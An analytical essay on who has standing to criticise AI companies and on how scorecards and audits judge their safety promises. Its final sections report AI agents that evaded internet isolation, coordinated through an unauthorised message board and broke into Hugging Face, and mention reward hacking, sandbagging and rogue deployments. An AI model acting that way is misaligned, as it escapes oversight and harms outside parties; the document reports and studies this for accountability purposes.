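Critics can also lack standing because the matter is none of their business. Radzik (2012), in *On the Virtue of Minding Our Own Business*, observes that when someone tells us to mind our own business, we reply that the matter is our business, rather than denying that we need to mind our own. She thinks that minding one's own business is a virtue, though she considers the objection that any genuine moral matter must be everyone's business.

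Todd gives the example of a man who keeps interrupting his partner. An acquaintance may be right to feel indignant, but it probably isn't their place to say anything. Todd therefore treats this condition as a limit on expressing blame, whereas a hypocrite isn't entitled even to feel it.

Herstein describes a related practice in which only people with a certain status may make a criticism. Family members, for instance, may say things to one another that they wouldn't accept from a stranger. This is the closest thing in the philosophy of standing to a rule that critics must be insiders. Herstein doesn't claim that such practices are justified, but he suggests that they protect things like autonomy, privacy and valuable relationships. A couple can appeal to these values to keep a quarrel private, and a company can appeal to them when, for example, outsiders take sides in a dispute between two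 of its managers. But these values give a company little protection against complaints that it is endangering people outside it.

Snedegar, in *Meddlesome blame and negotiating standing*, adds that people may not have settled in advance whose business something is. Someone who accuses a critic of meddling may then be trying to draw a new boundary, not pointing to an existing one. If a developer says that decisions about releasing models are for the company alone, we should ask whether that boundary is already accepted. Snedegar thinks the people involved in a wrong should have considerable freedom to draw such boundaries, partly out of respect for victims. But if the wrong is exposing the public to danger, the public is involved, so the company can't draw the boundary by itself.

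### Bell's case against standing

Macalester Bell argued in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013) that we should give up these conditions. She pointed out that we don't say people lose the standing to blame when they blame others in a mean, petty or arrogant way, and she saw no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. We can learn from corrupt people as well as good ones, so a hypocrite's blame may still educate us or motivate us to improve. Bell also worried that if people couldn't blame others for things they had done themselves, hardly anyone could blame anyone for lying.

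Fritz and Miller answer the worry about lying well, because on their account a liar who blames herself for her lies can still blame other liars. They also answer the worry about arrogance, because an arrogant person, unlike a hypocrite who exempts herself, may hold herself to the same standard as everyone else and merely be smug about meeting it.

Fritz and Miller reply to Bell's point about learning from hypocrites by saying that she has confused the value of blame with the right to blame. The distinction is sound. If I read your diary and discover that you need help, I may do you a great deal of good, but I had no right to read it. Bell could still ask what this right amounts to if a critic without it can speak truly and to good effect. In *Standing and Accountability*, Radzik reports complaints that philosophers have been "maddeningly unclear" about what standing is. Herstein's fairly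 modest answer is that the target may disregard a demand from a critic who lacks standing.

Some sceptics think that the hypocrite's only fault is her failure to blame herself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. This is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains that you were slow to reply to him. That seems true, but a sceptic could accept it and still deny that the colleague has lost the right to complain.

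Bell's point about learning matters in disputes between AI companies. If two developers had equally poor safeguards and each accused the other, both might be hypocrites, but the public would learn something about both. It would be much worse off if they stayed silent. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, raises the same difficulty more generally, since even hypocritical blame can seem better than saying nothing. Fritz and Miller can agree, because they allow that other considerations may justify blame from someone who lacks standing.

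### Five critics

Even if Bell is wrong and standing matters, the grounds for losing it don't divide critics into insiders and outsiders. For example, a farmer who has never heard of Anthropic could die in a pandemic that someone started with its model's help. She has no part in building or funding the model, so she isn't complicit. The matter is also her business, though the company might say otherwise, because she is exposed to the risk, like a town downwind of a chemical plant.

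The townspeople may complain about the plant without proving that it will leak, because requiring proof would exclude everyone who hadn't already won the argument. Likewise, the company can't disqualify its critics merely by answering that its model is safe. Critics do need some reason to think that the danger is serious, and Anthropic has given them one by publishing a policy about catastrophic risks from its models.

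So imposing a risk on everyone makes the matter everyone's business, but only as far as the risk extends. The farmer can complain about weak filters, and about a misleading report on them, because these affect how much danger she is in. The same argument doesn't let her complain about an executive's divorce. Nor does being entitled to reproach the company entitle her to punish it, for example by harassing its staff. Radzik (2011), in *On Minding Your Own Business*, criticises Stephen Darwall's theory of accountability because it implies that everyone may sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed.

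A rival developer can't be meddling when it complains, because a pandemic would also kill its employees. It is much more likely to be hypocritical. On Fritz and Miller's account, it lacks standing if its own safeguards have similar weaknesses and it makes excuses for them. But people within a company disagree, and an engineer who blames her own employer just as severely isn't a hypocrite. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and signed the statement against Anthropic, but he would be a hypocrite only if he were to blame for similar failings and unwilling to blame himself for them. A rival with excellent safeguards may still want to damage a competitor, which is a reason to check its facts but doesn't affect the rival's standing to blame.

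The obvious objection to an investor's blaming a company is that she is complicit in what it does. Cohen's examples of involvement include giving someone the means to do wrong, such as by selling him weapons. An investor who funds a company because it releases models quickly, and then blames it for releasing them too quickly, is open to this charge. But an investor who put in money so that she could press for better safeguards is more like Todd's secret opponent of the Nazis. People who buy shares from other shareholders give the company no money, though they stand to profit from what it does. We would need to know why an investor invested, and what she did afterwards, before deciding that she lacked the standing to blame the company.

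A former employee may have helped to build the system she now condemns. Todd discusses a man who left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world, later returned and became a devoted father, and at 45 blames a young man for leaving his family in the same way. Todd thinks the older man has regained his standing to blame, but can't talk as if such behaviour were beyond his understanding. A former employee who regrets her part in releasing a model can likewise blame those who stayed, but she should admit that she once found their reasons convincing.

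Her shares make this harder, because she will profit if the company succeeds. If she thinks the money comes from endangering people, we may wonder why she keeps it. But selling the shares wouldn't make the models safer, and if people believe her criticism, it may cost her money. Whether her shares or a confidentiality agreement have distorted her account is a separate question about her reliability as a witness.

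An academic might write that a company released a model without adequate tests, and also use that model to tidy up her footnotes. She hasn't released an untested model, so she hasn't broken the norm she is applying. If she had written that nobody should use the model, she would have broken her own rule, and she would be a hypocrite if she excused herself. Her subscription gives the company a little money, but paying for a product doesn't take away her standing to criticise it, just as a restaurant customer who has paid for dinner can still complain about a dirty kitchen.

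A company could accuse her of hypocrisy under a broader norm, such as the norm that we shouldn't endanger others. The academic and the farmer have probably both broken that one, since almost everyone has at some time endangered other people, if only by driving too fast. But Fritz and Miller call someone a hypocrite only if she has no good reason for blaming others and not herself. Both women can blame themselves for speeding, and they can also reasonably think that risking a pandemic is far worse.

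Some critics speak for other people, which may make their own record less important. Ray's *In Their Name* (2025) argues that when someone holds a wrongdoer to account in another's name, her own hypocrisy and complicity aren't enough to remove her standing. Ray writes about states that prosecute marginalised offenders, but the point seems to apply to a state that sues an AI company. Even if officials in California had been careless with AI themselves, the people they represent could still have a complaint.

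### What a company can say to distant critics

A company can reject strangers' criticism by arguing that they are wrong, or that they have too little evidence to accuse anyone. It can also decline to answer them individually. If everybody has the standing to blame Anthropic, the company can't owe each of several billion people a personal reply, but it could still owe the public an answer to the main complaints. Amodei's long reply to Nathan Calvin's nine complaints was addressed to one critic, but other people with the same concerns could read it.

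The company can also say that a critic doesn't understand what she is criticising. Yaure argues in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* that we care whether a critic has a stake, or is hypocritical or complicit, because these are convenient signs of whether she understands the alleged wrong. If Yaure is right, her distance from the company is at most a sign that she may have misunderstood something, and it matters little once we can examine her argument.

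### Blaming and evaluating

Much outside criticism isn't blame. Fritz and Miller think that to blame someone is to believe that she did wrong and to feel something like resentment or indignation as a result. A person can have the belief without the feeling, as when I judge that Caligula deserved blame for his murders but don't feel indignant about them now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that treat blame as a judgement risk confusing blaming people with judging them blameworthy.

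Many criticisms of safety claims don't even judge anybody blameworthy. A reader might say that a framework is inadequate because it doesn't specify what the company will do if a model fails a test, or that a claim of low risk is unsupported because the company tested only an earlier model. Both criticisms could be true even if the company's staff had done their best.

A critic can evaluate and make a demand in the same sentence. In Herstein's example, Caligula tells Nero, a fellow tyrant, that his rule is cruel, which both assesses Nero's conduct and hints that he should change it. Nero may ignore the hint because it comes from Caligula, but the assessment is still correct. Similarly, someone who calls a company's framework inadequate usually wants the company to improve it. If she lacks standing, the company may disregard her wish, but its framework is still inadequate.

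People sometimes reply to an evaluation by saying "Let's see you do better". Snedegar, in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, describes a family of theories on which we have standing to blame people only if we comply with the norm in question better than they do. Even if this is a reasonable condition on blame, it would be a strange condition on evaluation. A passenger who has never built a ship can still see that the lifeboats won't hold everyone on board.

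Herstein suggests that something like standing may apply to reasons for belief as well as reasons for action. This is plausible when a critic asks us to take her word. Todd mentions a film critic who gives a glowing review to a film that nearly everyone later considers a disaster. Her readers have reason to trust her less next time, and she can't restore their trust just by admitting the mistake. An AI researcher with a record of false alarms is in a similar position if she only tells us that a framework is bad. But if she points out that the company tested its filters in English and then claimed that they worked in every language, we can check the company's report instead of relying on her word.

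## What can be judged from public documents

How much an outsider can establish from public documents depends on what she is judging. For example, a critic can learn from a company's report that it tested its filters only in English, but not whether the filters work in other languages.

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test each new model's filters before release, and later announces that the risk of misuse is low. A critic could ask four questions.

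| Question | Evidence needed | Can published text alone answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company promise? | The policy, its definitions and footnotes, and earlier versions | Yes, though vague wording may allow several reasonable answers |
| Did it do what it promised? | Records of what its staff did | Only if keeping the promise leaves a public trace, as publishing a report does |
| Is the promise adequate? | The policy, a standard to compare it with, and knowledge of which precautions work | Often, if something important is missing. Rarely, if the question is whether a well-described precaution would work |
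| Is the risk estimate right? | Test results, the conditions of the tests, and often the model itself | No, though text can show that the company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion |

Anyone can check whether a company wrote in its policy that experts "will" test its filters or that they "may". It is harder to find out whether the experts tested them in time, because the company might have published nothing about it. A critic can object that the policy lets the company choose experts who depend on it for money, but she can't tell from the policy whether the experts it chose were competent. To know whether the risk is low, she would need the test results, and probably access to the model.

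Published text usually supports unfavourable judgements better than favourable ones. One serious gap can show that a policy is inadequate, but a policy without gaps may still describe precautions that don't work.

### Marking the promises

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which commitments appear in twelve companies' safety frameworks. Nine of the companies give conditions for halting deployment plans and eight give conditions for halting development, though a company can mention a halt without binding itself to one.

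*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on how firm and specific their commitments were. No company got more than 50% for its policy on stopping development when safeguards fall short, and eight got 25% or less. xAI, one of the four that got 50%, had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A reader who thinks this score is generous can dispute it, because the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind it.

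The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage risk. They took their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces it, and assigns responsibility for these tasks. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scored zero if its framework didn't mention the criterion, and it scored lower for saying it "may" do something than for saying it "will". Two researchers marked the frameworks first, and two others checked the marks for consistency.

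Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so these marks don't mean that Anthropic has taken a third of the precautions it needs. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment on each criterion from anyone in the group, which makes it harder for companies to claim that better promises are impractical. However, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to make promises that it will seldom have to act on.

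Some of the gaps are obvious from the text. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Outsiders can see this omission, and argue that a limit on risk should include a probability, without access to OpenAI's laboratories.

Other omissions are deliberate, and the critic then has to answer the company's reasons. Cohere leaves out the risk that models might copy themselves or act on their own, saying that studies of how likely this is lack mature methods. The critic could argue that weak evidence of a danger isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for better studies is unwise if the harm would be irreversible. Replying only that other companies cover this risk wouldn't be enough.

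Outsiders can also compare versions of a policy. Google DeepMind set a threshold at models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave double the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. In the next version, it referred to "historical rates" and gave no number. The new wording is vaguer, but outsiders can't tell from the text whether staff now apply a looser standard or just describe it less precisely. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish their reasons for such changes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

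### Promises of third-party review

The marks for external audit show how much can turn on wording.

- G42 got 90%. It promised annual external audits of its compliance with the framework, and said it would ask outside experts for advice on its assessments.
- Anthropic got 75%. It promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited this to whether it had followed its procedures, and excluded whether they had worked.
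- OpenAI got 50%. It required outside checks of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but didn't promise an audit of whether it followed its framework.
- Google DeepMind got 10%, as did Meta and xAI. They mentioned the possibility of using outside expertise without committing themselves to an audit.

The marks are for promises, so they don't show that outsiders examine G42 nine times as thoroughly as Google DeepMind. A company that invites outsiders in without having promised to would get no credit for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies, describes Google DeepMind as having external testing partnerships, though it questions the independence of testers the company pays.

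G42's mark for external audits looks generous, even as a measure of what the company promised. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 only 25% for internal audits, because checking that staff comply with a policy differs from checking that the precautions work. But G42 described its external audits as compliance checks too. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. This doesn't show that they favoured G42, but it is a good reason to read their explanations as well as their marks.

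Anthropic's mark is out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, but the current version also provides for outside experts to review the content of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers marked them again. xAI had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but in its revised framework it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of what it publishes.

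The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by the middle of 2026, so their marks may no longer reflect their current policies. The Institute's reviewers still criticised Google DeepMind for having no audit mechanism, which suggests that its mark for external review wouldn't have risen much.

### Checking whether companies kept their word

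xAI had undertaken to share evaluation results, and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues could point this out without any help from xAI.

Most promises aren't so easy to check. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these for each of the sixteen companies, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers answered every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time.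 The whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple got 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point for a question if they found no adequate public documentation. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and can't do, was a commitment to publish. They accept that a company may have kept the others without publishing evidence. So a zero means that the company hasn't shown that it kept its promise, and it would be wrong to quote the score as proof that the company broke its promise.

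The researchers gave companies the point for any commitment that didn't apply to them. This helps explain why labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%. Half the companies didn't make models that produce either, so they got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%.

The method can overrate companies as well as underrate them, because a company could get a point despite doing something that undermined the promise. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for consistency, because the White House hadn't said what protecting children required.

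The lowest average was for protecting model weights, though Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in their text but full marks in their table. Readers can find the mistake because the researchers published every score, which most companies do not do for their own assessments.

Some companies had already published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing documents on its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers counted only information that a company shared beyond what it made public. Meta's reading isn't absurd, since governments and rivals can read public documents. But the companies had made a separate commitment to report publicly, so the promise to share information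 would have added little if publication were enough. (Meta still got three of the four points for sharing information, on other evidence.)

The disagreement with Salesforce was about evidence. The company cited its scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but didn't say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. If the scheme did cover them, Salesforce could have answered the objection in one sentence.

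### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it gathered material on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping far more capable systems under control), governance, and information sharing. It used the companies' own documents, news reports and independent tests, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

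Seven experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew about, and could weight each indicator as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The scores below use the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
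|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences between these grades mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 of a point, and one page of the full report still shows a C+.

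A single grade can also hide opposite judgements. Between the two editions, Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The reviewers may have thought that a more detailed policy made up for a weaker promise, or the change in the panel's membership may have affected the grade. Readers can't find out which, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

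Claims about particular promises are easier to check than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened its coverage of the Index with the finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anyone who has the old and new policies can test that finding for the pledges to pause.

Some of the indicators have little to do with how carefully a company builds its models. Under information sharing, the Institute counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still publish everything it knows about its models. But these are only two of the ten indicators in that area, so they can't account for most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

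### What silence shows

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Their answers may have given the reviewers more to praise, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer surveys. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice when companies control what they disclose.

xAI's score fell by almost half in the edition for which it first failed to answer, but silence can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers failed it on current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children, which are evidence of what its product did. They also complained that its risk assessments contained no data on AI research and development. That might mean that xAI did no tests, or that it did them and kept the results to itself.

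How much we should infer from a company's silence about a precaution depends on how likely the company would be to announce it if it had taken it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company has taken some precaution, and we trust it not to claim one that it hasn't taken. If companies that take the precaution announce it 90% of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If they announce it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%. In general, if *p* is the initial chance and *q* is how often companies that take the precaution announce it, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

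Schemes that reward outsiders for finding flaws belong near the 90% end, since they can't work unless outsiders know about them. If a company hasn't announced one, it probably doesn't have one. Protecting model weights is different, because describing the protections in detail could help thieves. Wang and colleagues gave a zero in both cases, but the zero is much stronger evidence in the first case that the practice is missing.

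They did find that for each question about protecting weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. So companies can evidently disclose something about security, and a company that publishes nothing can't justify this merely by pointing to the danger of publishing everything.

Not publishing a safety framework is itself a failure if the company promised to publish one. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that made this promise at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and hadn't kept it. The table of marks covers only published frameworks, so Cohere, which published one, has a public mark of 8%, while the six companies that didn't publish have no mark.

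Reviewers don't always count a lack of public information against a company. When the Institute's panel considered how companies treat staff who raise concerns, some reviewers found too little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. But retaliation might go unreported because staff are afraid to complain.

The reviewers sometimes treated missing evidence as proof that something had not been done. For example, they concluded that no company conducts human uplift trials on the flagship models covered by the Index. These trials measure how much a model helps people do harm. Since the Institute relies on public information and voluntary answers, the safer conclusion is that no company has disclosed such a trial.

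### Correcting the record by publishing

A company that gets an unfair zero can respond by publishing more about what it does. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, and they praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments alongside what it has done about them. AI Lab Watch has long argued that developers should announce their good practices and demonstrate that they follow them, partly so that they get credit and other developers copy the practices. Companies can also disclose their practices by answering the Institute's survey. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies' answers to the previous edition's survey gave the public important new information.

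Companies can't always publish more detail. Doing so could help thieves, and some of the information may belong partly to a government or another company that would have to agree to its release. A detailed promise may also expose the company to legal claims. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a good answer to a company that wants credit for a promise without being held to it, but not to one that has promised a government to keep something secret. Such a company could let an auditor see the evidence instead.

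Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that frontier developers are disclosing less, and that the transparency of companies building large general-purpose models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. If this continues, companies' scores in assessments based on public documents could fall even if they are as careful as ever, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if they became less careful.

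Publishing corrects the record only if what the company publishes is true. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stanford HAI warns that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. A company could gain a point on the White House scorecard by announcing a programme for detecting spies among its staff, even if the programme employed only one investigator, who had never caught anybody. Someone would have to inspect the programme itself to establish its size and results.

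## What auditors with access can judge

If a company says it has a programme for detecting spies among its staff, an auditor can ask to see the programme's budget and case files and interview the people who run it, which a reader of the company's website can't do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving auditors this kind of access to all frontier developers.

They define a frontier AI audit as work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluating means measuring or analysing properties of a model or company, such as how easily people can get round a model's filters. Public scorecards, however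 careful, don't count as audits under this definition.

Brundage and colleagues say that audits of this kind didn't exist at the end of 2025, but they also count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first. These claims are hard to reconcile, though Brundage and colleagues admit that the least demanding audits they describe wouldn't qualify as audits in some other fields. Some of the contributors work for METR, so they have a stake in the demand for audits as well as experience with similar work.

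### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has tested a model for three weeks knows much less than one who has spent years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state a level of assurance, so that readers know how confident the auditor is and what she has taken on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without its filters, and some internal documents about it | Gaps between the documents and what staff do, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
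| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in anything she didn't sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, any process she chooses to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
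| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice by several teams | Methods of cheating that even well-funded experts haven't thought of |

At the first level, an auditor would typically conclude that she found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, and can detect negligence or a company that reports only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues intend the fourth level for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

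In January 2026 they thought only the first level was practical. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year, and the others possibly in 2027 if people invested quickly. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

An auditor who works from samples can catch carelessness more easily than fraud. Suppose a company has falsified ten of its 1,000 records of safety decisions. If the auditor reads 50 records chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that she sees none of the false ones. If the company had falsified 100 records, that chance would be less than 1%. So she will probably notice if false records are common, but she could easily miss a few important lies.

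An auditor can also be right about everything she examined and still mislead people about the company. She may test the public model while staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The company may relax a filter after she leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may do harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of steps. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. They want auditors to examine whole companies, state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and withdraw a conclusion when its assumptions stop being true.

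Auditors also need criteria to judge a company against. These could come from laws, international standards, good industry practice or the company's own commitments, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. An auditor who measures a company against its own policy needn't agree with the policy, just as Raz's Catholic didn't have to accept rabbinical law. But to call the policy itself inadequate, she needs a standard from elsewhere, and the company may dispute that standard. In that respect she is much like someone who writes a public scorecard, except that she has seen more.

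### Whether staff followed a procedure, and whether it works

Suppose a company's policy requires two managers to read and sign the test results before the company releases a model. An auditor finds both signatures, dated the day before the release. Interviewing the managers might satisfy her that they read the results, but she still wouldn't know whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model.

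To find out, she has to examine the tests. She can repeat some of them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend at the second level, to see whether the company reported its results honestly. But a test that gives the same result twice may still be poor, either because its questions have little to do with the danger or because the model deliberately performs worse during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. So she also has to design her own tests and attack the safeguards as hard as a determined criminal would.

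A company can also break a good rule without doing harm, for instance by skipping a required test on a model that turns out to be safe. The auditor should still report the breach, because the next model may not be safe, but she shouldn't describe it as evidence that this one was dangerous.

The yearly outside review in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered only compliance, so Anthropic could have received a favourable verdict even if its procedures didn't work.

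### METR's risk assessments

METR has tried to assess the danger itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their research was progressing.

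METR investigated whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies. It defined this as a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

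Outsiders couldn't have reached this conclusion from public documents, because it depended partly on internal models and on monitoring that the companies don't fully describe. But it is about a particular month. METR finished its assessment on 16 March and, according to *Featured Research*, METR's list of its publications, released the report on 19 May. METR expected agents to become capable of much more robust rogue deployments within months, so its conclusion may already have been out of date when the public could first read it.

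In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called its assessment the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. But in the assessment itself, METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements may be true if earlier assessments were even weaker.

Access also lets auditors disagree with a company in detail, as METR did over Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone without access could have suspected that the models had crossed it, but would have had much less evidence.

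People who read METR's reviews are still outsiders. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, readers could see what METR had concluded but couldn't check whether the evidence supported it. An audit gives them a second opinion from someone who has seen more than they have and has less reason than the company to be optimistic, but they still have to decide how far to trust the auditor.

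### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got round controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

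OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

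OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as described by Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using a message board, and decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation.
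- From 8 July the attack developed, and it peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and on 20 July staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. These engineers had part of the evidence for about seven weeks, and they had more access than any outside critic. The public first heard of the break-in from its victim.

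OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is harder to judge whether staff were careless. Letting the evaluation continue may have been reasonable if alerts like the one in June usually turned out to be harmless, but it is much harder to defend if such alerts were rare. An auditor could settle this by asking for the other alerts and what became of them, but METR asked how the agents had behaved, not how well staff had responded.

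The June alert also shows that staff can follow a procedure that doesn't work. The tool detected something suspicious, and staff investigated and made a decision, so an auditor who checked only that somebody had dealt with the alert could have recorded a success.

#### What METR confirmed

It would be misleading to say simply that METR confirmed OpenAI's account, because METR had very different grounds for the various things it reported.

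It tested some claims itself. To check whether it had records from the right agents, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. It also estimated when the agents had acted, and compared its estimates with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

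Other claims came from OpenAI, and METR only found them plausible. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through one of its systems. METR said this fitted its own understanding, but it hadn't investigated carefully. OpenAI also attested that it had redacted nothing from the records of the agents' work. METR noticed no sign of redaction, which is some evidence for this, though careful redaction might leave none.

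METR didn't examine some important questions. Axios reports that OpenAI found its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, because models were sometimes rewarded after using methods they weren't supposed to use. METR's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repetition. METR also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and wasn't asked to check it.

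The Decoder reports that METR would like a fuller investigation after such incidents, in which investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. In its six days, METR was able to give the public a detailed account of what the agents did, but a company could have an accurate account of an incident and still choose the wrong remedy.

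#### Records too long to read

METR's access also gave it far more material than three people could read. It received about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do much of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model.

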